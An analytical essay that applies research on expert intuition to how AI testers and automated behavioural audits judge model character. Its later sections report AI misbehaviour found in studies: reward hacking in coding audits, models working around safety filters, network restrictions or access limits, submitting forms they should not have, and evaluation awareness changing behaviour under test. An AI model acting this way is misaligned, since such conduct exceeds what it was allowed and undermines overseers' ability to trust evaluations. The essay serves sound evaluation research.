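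People relying on unskilled intuition often answer an easier question in place of the hard one. Kahneman and Klein ask readers to guess the college grades of Julie, who read fluently at age four. Most people immediately think of a grade about as impressive as her early reading. They are judging how precocious she was and expressing that as a grade. If early reading correlates .30 with college grades, and Julie was two standard deviations above average as a reader, the best prediction is that her grades will be only 0.6 standard deviations above average (.30 × 2). The intuitive guess is about two standard deviations above.

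The guess about Julie and the fire officer's sense of danger both come quickly, with no visible reasoning. Kahneman and Klein argue that people cannot tell from how an intuition feels which kind it is, so they have to look at its source. In an interview with McKinsey Quarterly, Klein, the more sympathetic of the two towards intuition, said that people should treat a gut feeling as important evidence but not act on it without checking it. Kahneman allowed that someone under time pressure may have no choice but to follow a gut feeling.

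### Feedback that misleads

Practice with quick feedback can also teach people the wrong lesson. The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls settings where this happens "wicked". He gives an example, taken from the physician Lewis Thomas, of an early twentieth-century doctor who often sensed which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. The doctor checked by feeling their tongues and did not wash his hands between patients. Many of those he suspected did fall ill, because he had infected them.

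Everything looked favourable to the doctor because he had many patients, learned the result within weeks, and saw his predictions come true. A colleague who scored his predictions against the outcomes would have found them highly accurate. To expose the error, someone would have had to compare the suspected patients he examined with suspected patients he did not examine.

A less dramatic version can arise whenever a judgment affects what happens next. A manager who expects great things of a new employee may give her the best projects, and her success then seems to confirm his judgment of her. Other feedback is incomplete, as when an admissions officer never learns how the applicants he rejected would have done.

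### Skill at one task and not another

Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, explained why researchers disagreed about experts. Those who studied judgment had mostly looked at experts on human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, while those who admired expertise had looked at fields such as physics, where the objects of study are stable. Kahneman and Klein reproduce his lists of professions in which experts perform well and poorly.

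| Performance of experienced professionals | Professions |
|---|---|
| Good | Livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters, insurance analysts |
| Poor | Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors, intelligence analysts |
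| Good at some tasks and poor at others | Nurses, physicians, auditors |

Shanteau found that experts did better in professions where outcomes were predictable, where they had plenty of experience and good feedback, and where the thing they judged did not change. A soil sample, unlike a defendant, stays the same while someone examines it. The professions in the "poor" row also supplied much of the evidence for statistical rules, so we can learn little about grain inspectors from the average result of comparisons between experts and rules.

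Kahneman and Klein suspect that most professions belong in the last row, and call this uneven skill fractionated expertise. An auditor may judge "hard" figures such as accounts receivable well and signs of fraud much less well, probably because of differences in feedback. The auditor finds out whether customers pay what they owe, but if a fraud succeeds, he goes on believing that the accounts were honest. Weather forecasters are similarly better at predicting temperature than hail.

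Success at one task can make people trust an expert too readily at another. A financial analyst who is good at judging whether a company will sell more products may use the same knowledge to say that its shares are cheap, a judgment at which he probably has no skill. Some professionals know the limits of their skill. Structural engineers, for example, send questions about chemicals to chemical engineers. Klein thinks that clear feedback and direct consequences for error make people more careful about these limits. Kahneman worries more about psychotherapists and financial analysts, who see the short-term effects of their work but get sparse and ambiguous feedback on their long-term predictions.

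### When rules beat people, and what it takes to build one

Kahneman and Klein name two conditions in which statistical rules clearly do better than people. One is very low validity, where the cues predict the outcome only weakly. For example, few borrowers default, and no single fact about an applicant reveals whether they will. A statistician with thousands of past loans can detect small differences that a loan officer would miss, and a formula will use them consistently.

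The other condition is very high validity, where people know what to do but occasionally fail to do it. Automatic trains at airports are an example. A driver could learn the task completely and still lose concentration once in ten thousand trips.

This account fits most of the evidence, but Kahneman and Klein developed it after the results were known. The eight studies that favoured experts in the Minnesota meta-analysis don't clearly support it, because they had no obvious feature in common, though nobody had rated their tasks for validity. *The moderating effects of problem characteristics* makes the related prediction that experts' advantage over novices is greatest when a problem is moderately structured and smallest at both extremes. In its experiment, experts were more accurate than novices on a moderately structured problem. But experts who are more accurate than novices can still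 be less accurate than a formula.

Having a rule to use is another matter. Kahneman and Klein list five requirements for building one:

- The designers must be confident that they know which variables matter.
- They need a reliable and measurable criterion.
- They need a body of similar cases.
- The benefit must justify the cost.
- Conditions must be stable enough that the rule will not soon become obsolete.

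Sarbin's university, with thousands of students and a grade for each, met all five conditions, whereas a company considering a merger meets almost none of them. Even a good rule needs supervision, because circumstances may change without anyone updating it, but people who supervise an automatic system tend to become less watchful.

Many decisions have too few cases for a statistical rule and too little feedback for skilled intuition, and Kahneman and Klein did not settle how to make them. Kahneman told McKinsey Quarterly that people need checklists most when validity is low, since a checklist can at least restrain overconfidence. Klein prefers checklists for repetitive, predictable work such as preparing an aircraft for take-off, because in a confused situation it takes expertise to know whether an item applies. He thinks most business decisions fall well short of high validity but have enough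 structure to make an executive's intuition worth hearing. Kahneman is more suspicious of intuition when the problem is nearly unique.

### Judging validity before the expert has a record

Kahneman and Klein's advice is most useful if an organisation can apply it before it knows whether the expert is right. They admit that determining the validity of a setting is "not always easy". They judged political forecasting to be an unpredictable setting because experts had failed at it. If experts' failures were the only evidence that a setting is unpredictable, the advice to distrust experts in such settings would mean little more than distrusting experts who have failed.

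Experts' poor predictions also don't show that a setting is unpredictable. Baseball scouts had years of practice, and players' records contained valid information about their future performance, yet scouts overlooked important statistics and gave too much weight to whether a player looked the part. Judging by the scouts' results, an observer would have thought players' performance less predictable than it was. People seem to have made the same mistake about some of Tetlock's long-range questions.

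A statistician can measure how predictable outcomes are, without using the expert's judgments, by fitting past outcomes to the available cues. In the lens model, this measure is Rₑ. But it covers only recorded cues, so it would have missed the nurses' unpublished signs of infection. It also requires known outcomes, and anyone who has those can usually score the expert against them directly.

Without outcome data, people can still reason about how the setting works. The argument about share prices requires no data on any particular stock picker, and it is biologically plausible that an infection produces signs before a blood test detects it. Such reasoning is most convincing in extreme cases. It helps much less with the questions organisations usually face, such as whether a job interview contains valid cues to performance.

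The opportunity to learn is easier to check. An organisation can ask how many similar cases the expert has judged, how soon the result came, and whether the expert also heard about the cases that went the other way. If the answers are poor, there is little reason to credit the expert with skilled intuition, however impressive their career. Good answers don't prove skill, because the feedback may have misled the expert, as it did the typhoid doctor. The test should be applied to each expert separately, since skill can vary within a profession. Court judges are on Shanteau's list of poor performers, yet about one in ten of the bail judges in Angelova and colleagues' study did better than the algorithm.

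Some researchers have tried to assess experts without knowing the right answers. A good judge should at least give similar verdicts on similar cases and different verdicts on different ones. Mellers and colleagues call tests of this "silver standards". In one study they cite, 27 general practitioners estimated the probability of heart failure in 45 patients, five of whom appeared twice with the same facts. A doctor's two estimates differed by more than 20 percentage points in 13% of the repeated cases. Weiss, Brennan and colleagues (2009), in *Criteria for performance evaluation*, tested an index of this kind on mental arithmetic and golf putting, and it was strongly related to accuracy among experienced golfers.

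Golf may make consistency look like a better sign of skill than it is in other fields, since a golfer who putts consistently is usually aiming at the hole. Among Goldberg's psychologists, consistency did not predict accuracy. Judges who contradict themselves on identical cases can't be very accurate, so a consistency test can identify bad judges but not good ones.

Klein's field often identifies experts by reputation rather than by evidence of performance, as Militello did when she asked managers to nominate experts. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, warn against studying how recognised experts reason without checking that they perform better. Colleagues may admire someone for fluency or confidence, which also contribute to the illusion of validity.

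To confirm that an expert has skill, somebody has to score predictions that are clear enough to be scored. Open Philanthropy, which funds research on forecasting, found that old long-range forecasts were often too vague to mark as right or wrong. Scoring also takes more cases than people expect. Someone tossing a coin would get at least 14 of 20 yes-or-no predictions right about 6% of the time, so an expert with that record might only have been lucky. An expert who makes four predictions a year would need five years to make 20.

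## Do testers of AI models meet the conditions for skilled intuition?

When an AI company's testers try a new model, they notice how it behaves in their own conversations and predict how it will behave with everyone else after release. Kahneman and Klein set two conditions for trusting intuition, a predictable setting and a chance to learn it. A tester can meet both when noticing the model's behavior but neither when predicting it. How well testers can judge a model also depends on the trait. Anyone can see a gushing tone in a single reply, but a model that occasionally deceives its users may seem honest through a hundred conversations.

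### What informal testers do

*From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 51 volunteers from social media about how they judge AI models outside formal tests. Nearly all had a technical background, and 92% used AI tools every day. About 82% had "vibe-tested" a model, which means judging it by trying their own prompts or tasks on it. The table gives the most common answers to two of the questions.

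| What they do when testing | Share | What matters most to them in the answers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try tasks from their own work | 74% | Correctness | 92% |
| Compare answers from different models | 65% | Clarity and structure | 59% |
| Check tone, style or personality | 49% | Fit with their own work | 41% |
| Give vague instructions on purpose | 45% | Tone or style | 33% |
| Use a small set of personal test prompts | 39% | Consistency | 20% |
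| Run the same prompt again | 39% | Handling of ambiguity | 18% |

These testers mostly want to know whether a model is good at their own work. Only 10% use a consistent set of prompts and about half improvise, so two testers who disagree about a model may have asked it quite different things. About a quarter think that benchmarks, the standard tests with published scores, measure trustworthiness and safety badly, but the methods in the table would expose an untrustworthy model only by luck.

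Most of the volunteers (86%) had used a model that felt much better or worse than its scores suggested. Either the benchmarks missed something or the impressions were wrong. The survey doesn't show which, because nobody checked the impressions against anything else.

Itzhak and colleagues also collected 40 public comparisons of models from YouTube, Reddit, blogs and news sites. Language models picked out the passages in which a reviewer judged a model on a specific task, and the researchers checked the results by hand. The reviewers varied their prompts in seven main ways, such as how much they left unsaid and how strict a format they demanded. They judged the answers on ten qualities, including clarity, tone, reliability, trustworthiness and how human the model seemed. The researchers picked the comparisons for variety, so the list covers what reviewers may care about, but not how often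 they care about it.

### Which traits a tester can judge

A company's own testers spend more time with each model and look specifically at its character. Whether to trust their intuition depends on whether a conversation contains signs of the trait they are judging, and whether they later find out if their impression was right.

| Trait | Does it show in a test conversation? | Does the tester find out later? |
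|---|---|---|
| Tone and clarity | Yes, often in one reply | Yes, users soon comment on it |
| Refusing harmless requests | Yes, because the tester knows the request is harmless | Yes, users complain |
| Flattery | Yes if it is gross, less so if it is subtle | Partly, because many users like it |
| Confident false statements | Only if the tester knows or checks the facts | Sometimes, when somebody catches one |
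| Rare harmful replies | Seldom | Only if a user reports one |
| Effects on users over months | No | Slowly, if at all |
| Good behaviour only during tests | No | Perhaps after an incident |

Some evidence suggests that people agree when they judge tone. Itzhak and colleagues had six graduate students compare pairs of answers to coding questions on behalf of an imagined user, such as a beginner. When the questions came straight from a benchmark, any two students agreed 98% of the time on which tone suited the user better, but they agreed hardly more often than chance on which answer seemed more human. The sample was tiny, and the researchers had left out answers on which their model judges disagreed too much, which may have made the comparisons easier. Still, if a tester finds a model curt, other people will probably notice it too, whereas they may not share an impression that it feels less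 alive. Because a model that nearly everyone finds curt is curt, agreement is also closer to accuracy for tone than for most traits.

Flattery is harder to recognize. Users complained within days about OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, but milder flattery is pleasant and easy to mistake for a good answer. In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, a newsletter post about the episode, Lambert (2025) quotes the AI researcher John Schulman, who thinks sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and picks the better answer. Schulman meant the people who supply training data, but testers who judge replies to their own prompts are in the same position. A colleague who only reads the transcript may be a better judge. Users' reactions can also mislead a tester, much as the typhoid doctor's patients misled him, because people may give a thumbs-up to an answer that merely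 agrees with them.

A false statement often gives no sign that it is false. If a model invents a court case, it will describe the case as fluently as a real one, and a tester will catch the error only by knowing the law or looking up the case. Experience with AI models may teach a tester to check more often, but it won't give them the subject knowledge needed to spot the error without checking.

For rare behaviour, the limits come from arithmetic. If a model does something harmful in a share p of conversations, the chance that a tester sees it at least once in n conversations is

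1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose a model shows a particular bad behaviour once in 1,000 conversations. A tester who has 100 conversations has about a 10% chance of seeing it. Ten such testers together have a 63% chance, and a team needs about 3,000 conversations to reach 95%. A product with a million conversations a day would produce the behaviour about 1,000 times daily. If a tester has 100 conversations and sees nothing wrong, the true rate of problems could still easily be 2%.

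Skill at reading replies doesn't change these figures. Testers can improve their chances only by guessing which situations provoke the behaviour and trying those, as red teams do. Even that can fail if the model has evaluation awareness, meaning that it recognises a test and may behave differently because of it. Years of practice on such a model could teach a tester only how it behaves in tests.

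When a model seldom shows a trait, a tester's report of seeing it is much better evidence than a report of not seeing it. A tester who has watched a model deceive a user has a transcript that others can read, while a tester who has seen nothing wrong may not have looked in the right place.

### How many models a tester has seen

Testers also get more practice at some tasks than at others. They read thousands of replies a year, and if one of them finds a reply condescending, a colleague can check that judgment the same day, so they can become good at noticing such faults. But when they predict how a release will turn out, each model is only one case. A tester who has worked on fifteen releases, two of which caused trouble, has two examples of what trouble looks like beforehand. Models that the company held back add no examples, since nobody saw what they would have done. A manager who wants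 to know how far to trust a tester's forecast should ask which earlier models the tester approved or warned about, and what happened to each.

What testers learned from past models may not apply to the next one. Some faults recur. Lambert points out that researchers were studying sycophancy long before the GPT-4o update, so a tester who learned its signs on one model can look for them in another. But a new training method can produce a fault that nobody has seen before. Kahneman and Klein give the example of firefighters in a skyscraper where the heat shielding on the structural supports is unexpectedly damaged. Their experience with other fires does not prepare them for how that building will behave. Similarly, a tester who learned on chatbots has had little practice with a model that works alone on a computer for hours. AI models also change every few months, unlike the soil samples that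 Shanteau's experts judged well.

Testers also have to tell a changed model from an ordinary run of odd replies. Lambert writes that strange models are common, that it can be very hard to say what is wrong with one, and that people can end up trying to convince themselves that a model is good or bad. Suppose the old model gives an odd reply in 2% of conversations. It would then give four or more odd replies in about one in seven samples of 100 conversations. A tester who sees four in 100 conversations with the new model may therefore feel that it has become twice as strange, even if it hasn't changed.

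Lambert adds that many people at leading AI companies, unlike the average user, use cleverly written prompts or special versions of the models. Their impressions may be accurate for their own use but a poor guide to what the public will experience.

### Conversation as an unstructured interview

Hands-on testing of AI models often works like an unstructured interview, in which the interviewer asks whatever comes to mind and forms an overall view of the candidate. The Minnesota meta-analysis linked interviews to poorer human predictions, and later experiments suggest why.

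Dana, Dawes and Peterson (2013), in *Belief in the unstructured interview*, asked why people keep trusting unstructured interviews. Participants predicted other students' grades from background information, sometimes with an interview as well. In some interviews, the interviewee answered at random. Interviews made the predictions worse, yet participants formed confident impressions even from random answers. Watching an interview instead of conducting it did little to help. When participants ranked the options, they preferred a random interview to none.

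Dana and colleagues point to two causes. One is sensemaking, interviewers' ability to make sense of virtually anything an interviewee says. Testers can easily do the same with language models, because a model's replies to the same prompt vary by chance. A tester who gets a terse reply and then a warm one may conclude that the model is moody, when a second try could have reversed the order. The other cause is dilution, in which irrelevant details lead people to give less weight to relevant facts. A manager who has spent half an hour with a charming model may give less weight to an evaluation that properly measured its flattery.

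Testers can also create the behaviour they are looking for. Swann, Giuliano and Wegner (1982), in *Where Leading Questions Can Lead*, proposed that leading questions mislead listeners in two ways. Listeners assume that the questioner had a reason for asking, and they may take the answer at face value even though the respondent was trying to cooperate. Companies train chatbots to cooperate, and a sycophantic one will do so too readily. If a tester asks a model whether it secretly resents its instructions, a dramatic answer may come from the question rather than a stable tendency of the model.

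People who write their own interview questions rate them as more valid than outside evaluators do, and the effort they spend raises their opinion of the questions without making the questions better. Testers may be similarly attached to their favourite prompts. In the survey by Itzhak and colleagues, 18% of volunteers had a "golden prompt", a test they always use to judge a model quickly.

The comparison with job interviews is unfair to testers in two ways, though. First, an employer uses an interview to guess how someone will behave in a different setting, whereas a chatbot's job is to talk to people. Trying it out is more like watching a candidate do a day's work, at least for tone and refusals. Second, a tester can put the same question to a model fifty times, starting afresh each time, and also put it to the previous model, which no interviewer can do with a candidate. Asking every candidate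 the same questions makes job interviews more reliable and modestly more predictive. Testers could easily get that benefit, but most don't try, judging by the minority in the survey who repeat their prompts. The comparison is fair for a model that will mostly carry out long tasks unsupervised, because a chat doesn't show how it behaves in that setting.

### Developers who misjudged their own speed

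*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known check of people's impressions of AI against a measurement. The researchers ran a randomised trial for METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. They recruited 16 developers who had worked on their large open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, averaging about two hours each, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly allowed or prohibited AI on each task. The developers logged the time they spent and usually recorded their screens.

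Before they started, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they believed AI had cut their time by 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. Outside experts had also predicted that AI would save time, with economists forecasting a saving of 39% and machine learning researchers 38%.

The slowdown is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. But even if AI added only 2% to the time tasks took, developers who believed it saved 20% were wrong by 22 percentage points. METR (2025) considered the finding that people are bad at estimating the speedup from AI much more robust than the finding that AI slows developers down.

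The developers logged the measured times themselves, for about fifteen tasks each, and still drew the wrong overall conclusion. They had never done the same task both with and without AI, and nothing during the work could show them the mistake. AI may also have made the work feel easier, and the developers may have judged their effort rather than their time. This is a guess, but a participant in a later METR study compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber.

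The slowdown is now out of date. METR (2026) began a second experiment with newer tools in August 2025, and in February 2026 it reported that ten of the original developers took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more). Another 47 new developers took 4% less time (from 15% less to 9% more). METR calls these results very weak evidence, because more developers now refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks they did not want to do without it. The experiment probably missed many of the tasks on which AI helped most, and METR thinks the true gain is larger. The belief that AI saves a fifth of the time was badly wrong in early 2025, but it may have been about right for the original developers a few months later without any improvement in their judgment.

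In a survey published in May, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much AI had changed their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast. Respondents estimated a smaller gain in the value of their work, 1.4 to 2 times depending on how METR phrased the question. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value of any group, perhaps because they knew how wrong earlier developers' estimates had been. METR weakly favours that explanation, though its staff may also have overcorrected or may do different work. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

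METR knows of only one study that has compared such self-reports with a field experiment on the same people and the same measure, its own trial of 16 developers. That trial also concerns usefulness, not character. To judge how much time AI saved, a developer has to estimate how long the work would have taken without it, whereas a tester can recognize a gushing reply without any such estimate. The result is therefore little reason to doubt testers who say that a model flatters, but a better reason to doubt broad verdicts, such as that users will be better off with the new model, because these depend on a comparison that no tester has seen.

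### Turning impressions into a procedure

Itzhak and colleagues went on to build a procedure that imitates informal testing:

1. A language model turns a short description of a user into a profile of how that user asks questions and what they value in an answer.
2. A language model rewrites benchmark problems as that user might pose them, while keeping the underlying task the same.
3. Two AI models answer each problem, and model judges compare the answers from the user's point of view on seven qualities, such as clarity and fit with the user's work. If only one answer passes the benchmark's tests, it wins. Otherwise, a weighted sum of the judges' verdicts decides.

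This procedure uses fixed steps to collect and combine evidence, which informal testers do by intuition, although model judges still make the individual comparisons. The researchers tried it on coding problems with four imagined users. The table shows how often GPT-5.1 beat GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller OpenAI model, on one of the two benchmarks they used.

| Imagined user | Original problems | Neutral rewording | Rewritten for the user |
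|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 3% | 6% | 77% |
| Intermediate learner | 1% | 2% | 55% |
| AI researcher | 8% | 10% | 43% |
| Advanced developer | 91% | 93% | 58% |

Both models solved nearly all the original problems, so their benchmark scores were almost the same. The judges' preferences on those problems mostly reflected style. GPT-5.1 tends to give short answers by default, while the smaller model writes long ones like a tutor's, which the judges thought a beginner would prefer. When the beginner's prompt asked for explanation, GPT-5.1 usually won. A tester who types bare questions and one who explains what they need could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the two models, and both could be right about their own use. Giving all seven qualities equal weight made little difference to the results, much as Dawes found for other predictions.

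The reversals are less certain because they rest on the model judges' opinions of the rewritten problems. The graduate students agreed with the model judges 89% of the time on the original problems, but only 50% of the time on the rewritten ones, where they agreed with one another only 40% of the time. Itzhak and colleagues call this part of the check inconclusive, since it covered only eight rewritten problems and students admitted to skimming the longer answers. Some judges were also among the models being compared. When the researchers excluded those judges' votes, GPT-5.1's share for the advanced developer fell from 58% to 40%, which turned a win into a loss.

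Nobody has checked whether a beginner who followed the procedure's choice would be happier with that model a month later. The experiments also did not test stability or safety, because each was a single exchange about a coding problem. So far, the procedure mainly covers clarity, tone and usefulness, which testers can already judge fairly well in conversation, and it covers none of the rare, slow or hidden tendencies they are likely to miss.

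## What formal metrics of a model's character measure

Developers use formal metrics partly to catch rare or hidden tendencies that testers miss in conversation. An automated audit can run thousands of sessions and set up situations that no tester would have time to act out. The scores resemble the clerk's numbers in Sarbin's study, but Sarbin knew from earlier students how his numbers related to grades, whereas developers seldom know how a score for honesty relates to how honestly a model behaves once people use it.

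### The missing criterion

Metrics of character don't meet most of Kahneman and Klein's five requirements for building a rule. The benefit probably justifies the cost when millions of people will use a model. But developers are unsure which variables matter, they have few past releases to learn from, and a new training method can make an old test obsolete. Their biggest problem is that they lack a reliable criterion. For honesty, the criterion would be something like the share of conversations in which the released model deceives its user, and nobody can count those because users rarely notice a convincing falsehood.

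An audit score is mechanical in the sense that a fixed procedure produces it. Unlike Meehl's rules, it is not actuarial, because nobody has used past cases to work out how models with a given score tend to behave later.

The closest thing developers have to a criterion is a record of what a model does while their own staff use it. Anthropic publishes some of this record in its system cards, the long documents on testing that it releases with each Claude model. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model had Anthropic's best results yet on the automated audit, ahead of Claude Mythos 5 and others. When Anthropic monitored internal use, it found Opus 5 trying to get around safety filters or network restrictions, or more rarely trying to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of the responses monitored, about the same rate as for Mythos 5.

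So the model with the better audit scores did not clearly behave better on the one measure taken from real work. This is weak evidence because it compares only two models on one of the many kinds of misconduct the audit covers. A better check would need audit scores and later conduct for many models. Even if a developer had both for ten models and found a correlation of .50, the true value could be from about −.19 to .86.

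Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the kind of conduct a criterion would have to count. In one type of case, Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server. In others, it submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, or worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact. To serve as a criterion, the list of incidents would also have to show how many there were for each model and how many opportunities each model had.

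### How an automated audit produces a score

Anthropic introduced an automated auditing agent with its Claude 4 models and later used it on models from OpenAI as well. Petri, a widely used open-source tool, works in a similar way. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, used it to test AI models that write code. One of the traits they studied was sycophancy, which they scored as follows:

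1. The researchers wrote a scenario for the auditor, a language model that runs the test. It described the behaviour to look for (a coding agent endorses a code change that has a real defect) and the setting (the agent is reviewing code in a software project).
2. The auditor made up the rest. It played the user and also wrote what the model under test, called the target, would see when it opened a file or ran a command. It had 60 turns to plan and carry out the audit, so it could change its approach if the target reported the defect.
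3. The program saved the whole exchange as a transcript.
4. Model judges read the transcript and scored the behaviour from 1 to 10 according to a rubric, a set of written scoring instructions.
5. The researchers averaged the scores of three judges and then averaged over 20 audits.

Anthropic's audit is much larger. According to *Automated Behavioral Audit*, an outside summary of the method, the company runs 2,300 sessions for each model, based on about 1,150 handwritten scenarios. The judge scores roughly 30 aspects of behaviour, including safety, honesty and character. The auditor can write the target's standing instructions, write replies as if the target had given them, and rewind a conversation to try another approach. It can therefore use a session to search for bad behaviour, not just to sample ordinary behaviour.

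Researchers first used Petri to find situations that provoke harmful behaviour, and only later adapted it to estimate how often such behaviour happens, which requires typical cases rather than the worst ones. If an auditor gets a model to endorse bad code in 12 of 20 audits, the auditor could usually provoke this behaviour within 60 turns, but that does not mean that 60% of programmers will have this problem.

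### How the auditor's information changes the score

Slater and colleagues tested whether giving the auditor more information would make it better at provoking bad behaviour. They gave some auditors an existing codebase to draw on, which earlier research had found made audits more realistic. Others got the abstract of a related benchmark and transcripts of the target's earlier performance on it. The rest got nothing extra.

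The clearest effects were on reward hacking, where a model gets credit for a task without doing it, for example by making a project's checks report success when the code doesn't work. The table shows the average scores, where higher means more reward hacking.

| Auditor | Target | Nothing extra | Codebase | Transcripts and abstract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.5 | 4.8 | 1.3 | 9.1 |
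| Grok 4.5 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 3.9 | 1.8 | 7.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Grok 4.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 6.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.7 | 1.4 | 4.8 |

Grok 4.5 did not change between these audits, but its score ranged from 1.3, close to the lowest possible, to 9.1, close to the highest. Changing only the auditor moved it from 1.7 to 4.8. A reader who saw just one of these scores could conclude that Grok 4.5 almost never cheats or that it nearly always does.

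The transcripts probably contributed little to the increase, since most of it remained when the researchers gave auditors only the abstract. The abstract describes how models cheat on impossible coding tasks, so it may have helped the auditors build scenarios that encouraged cheating. The increase disappeared when the researchers described reward hacking in the words of another team's study. The codebase still lowered scores with that description for three of the four pairs.

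The reason the codebase lowered scores matters more to developers, but the experiment can't identify it. Slater and colleagues suggest that the codebase may have made the auditor less inventive, so it missed chances to provoke cheating. If so, the lower scores understate the problem. They also suggest that the target may cheat less in a realistic project than in an obviously artificial one. In that case, the lower scores better reflect its behavior in real work. Choosing between these explanations requires the missing criterion, which is how often the model cheats in real work. One possible source is a record of real conversations with identifying details removed, and Slater and colleagues cite a 2026 OpenAI report on predicting a model's safety before release by simulating its deployment.

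A developer who tests every model in the same way can compare inaccurate scores only if the error is the same for every model, and here it was not. With GPT-5.6 Sol as auditor and no extra material, DeepSeek's model scored 5.7 for sycophancy and Grok scored 3.4. With the codebase, DeepSeek's score fell to 4.1 and Grok's rose to 5.0, which reversed their order. Each score came from 20 audits, so the reversal could be partly chance, but the researchers also found statistically significant differences between pairs in how the extra material affected all three behaviours they studied.

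The study was small, covered only coding tasks and found no consistent effect of the extra material on sycophancy or on compliance with harmful requests. It is evidence that audit scores can be unstable, but weaker evidence of how unstable a developer's own audit is, since a developer may use more scenarios and refine them over years. Slater and colleagues recommend trying several auditor models before relying on a result.

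### Agreement among judges

A score also depends on which model judges the transcript. Slater and colleagues measured agreement among their three judges with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance-level agreement. It was .63 for harmful compliance, .69 for reward hacking and .75 for sycophancy, which they describe as moderate. Two of the judges, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, ranked the transcripts in nearly the same order, with correlations of about .9. The third, MiniMax M2.5, agreed less with the other two, with correlations of .60 to .73.

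All three judges were language models, so these figures can't show whether people would have given the same scores. The close agreement between GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 could also come from shared errors, as the agreement among Goldberg's psychologists did, if both models learned similar habits from similar training data.

In *Loyalty Capture*, So and Imas (2026) compared automated scores with human ones and found an almost perfect match. They asked eight AI models to advise a fictional company on whether to cut an investment. Cutting it would raise short-term profits, and in some versions the higher profits would earn the chief executive a bonus. The models were told that they reported either to the chief executive or to the board or an outside auditor. The study measured how much of the investment each model recommended cutting.

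Two people independently scored 100 of the responses, and their scores correlated .990 and 1.000 with the automated ones. They also sorted the responses into categories. Each person's agreement with the automated labels was .970 on kappa, another statistic that corrects for chance.

This is a good result for a fairly easy task. The model stated its recommendation as a sum of money, so the main score mostly required reading a number. The sample was also under 2% of the study's 5,757 trials. If a type of error affected one trial in 100, a random sample of 100 would miss it about 37% of the time.

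So and Imas also used a model judge for the harder task of deciding how each response justified its advice, including whether it treated the bonus as a goal, calculated whether the cut would secure it, or raised the company's long-term interests only to dismiss them. When they checked about 500 of these cases with two other model judges, agreement ranged from .56 to .74, close to the range in the audit study. Rewording or reordering the judge's instructions also made some of the results less stable. The human readers checked only the recommendations, so their near-perfect agreement is no reason to trust a model judge to decide whether a response was evasive or manipulative.

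A judge from the same model family as the target may also share its blind spots and so miss its faults. In its tests of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic used the preceding version, Opus 4.7, to summarise training transcripts and to score how well the new model followed the company's written principles. A variant of Opus 4.7 was also one of the two auditors. Anthropic acknowledges that the scores may reflect the judge's biases. It found little sign that a judge gave higher scores when told that the work was Claude's, but that test can't detect a shared blind spot. Outside testers, including the UK government's AI Security Institute, provided a more independent check, though on a smaller set of scenarios.

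### Whether a test measures the trait it is named after

Judges who agree perfectly can still be scoring the wrong thing. Psychologists say a test has construct validity when it measures the trait it is named after. A test of "confidence" that mainly rewards talking loudly would lack construct validity, even if examiners scored it consistently.

Slater and colleagues used an existing sycophancy benchmark in which the user responds to a correct answer by asking whether the model is sure. The original scoring was based on apologetic language. But a model can apologise and keep its answer, which is polite rather than sycophantic, or drop a correct answer without apologising. The researchers added a model judge to check whether the answer had changed.

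The word "sycophancy" also covers different behaviour in different studies. In the benchmark, the model abandons a correct answer. In the coding audits, it endorses defective code under pressure. In So and Imas's study, it gives advice that favours its supervisor, who has not asked for anything, and a model that never flatters anyone could still do this. The models in that study recommended larger cuts when the chief executive's bonus was at stake. The increase was 8.1 percentage points if they reported to the chief executive and 4.3 if they reported to an outside auditor, a difference that was only weakly significant (p = .065, one-sided).

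If these behaviours had a common cause, a model that scored high on one test would tend to score high on the others. None of these studies checked whether this happens. Until someone does, a low score for sycophancy is evidence about one behaviour in one setting rather than about character in general. Testers have a small advantage here, because they can notice servility in forms that nobody has written a test for.

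### Models that suspect a test

Evaluation awareness also threatens construct validity, because a test may then measure only how a model behaves when it thinks someone is checking.

The executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 mentions "concerning hints" of evaluation awareness and a tendency for the model to reason about how its outputs would be graded. The AI Security Institute found that, when asked, Opus 4.8 could tell evaluations from real use with 79% accuracy, up from 68% for Opus 4.7. This accuracy doesn't measure how often the model notices an evaluation unprompted. It raised the possibility that it was being evaluated by itself in 26% of one set of tests and 1% of another.

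Anthropic also tested whether awareness of being evaluated changed the model's behaviour. When its researchers suppressed patterns of activity inside the model that were associated with the idea of being evaluated, the model became moderately more likely to cooperate with misuse, to deceive without being prompted and to leave out important information. Anthropic interpreted this to mean that awareness of a test may make the model slightly more honest and thorough. If that is right, the model would behave somewhat worse in real use than its test scores suggest.

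As a control, the researchers also suppressed patterns that should have had nothing to do with evaluation. Suppressing one of these reduced the model's remarks about being tested about as much as suppressing the evaluation-related patterns did. The change in behaviour may therefore have come from disturbing the model rather than from removing its awareness of the test. If so, the method can't measure how much that awareness matters, and it offers no reassurance.

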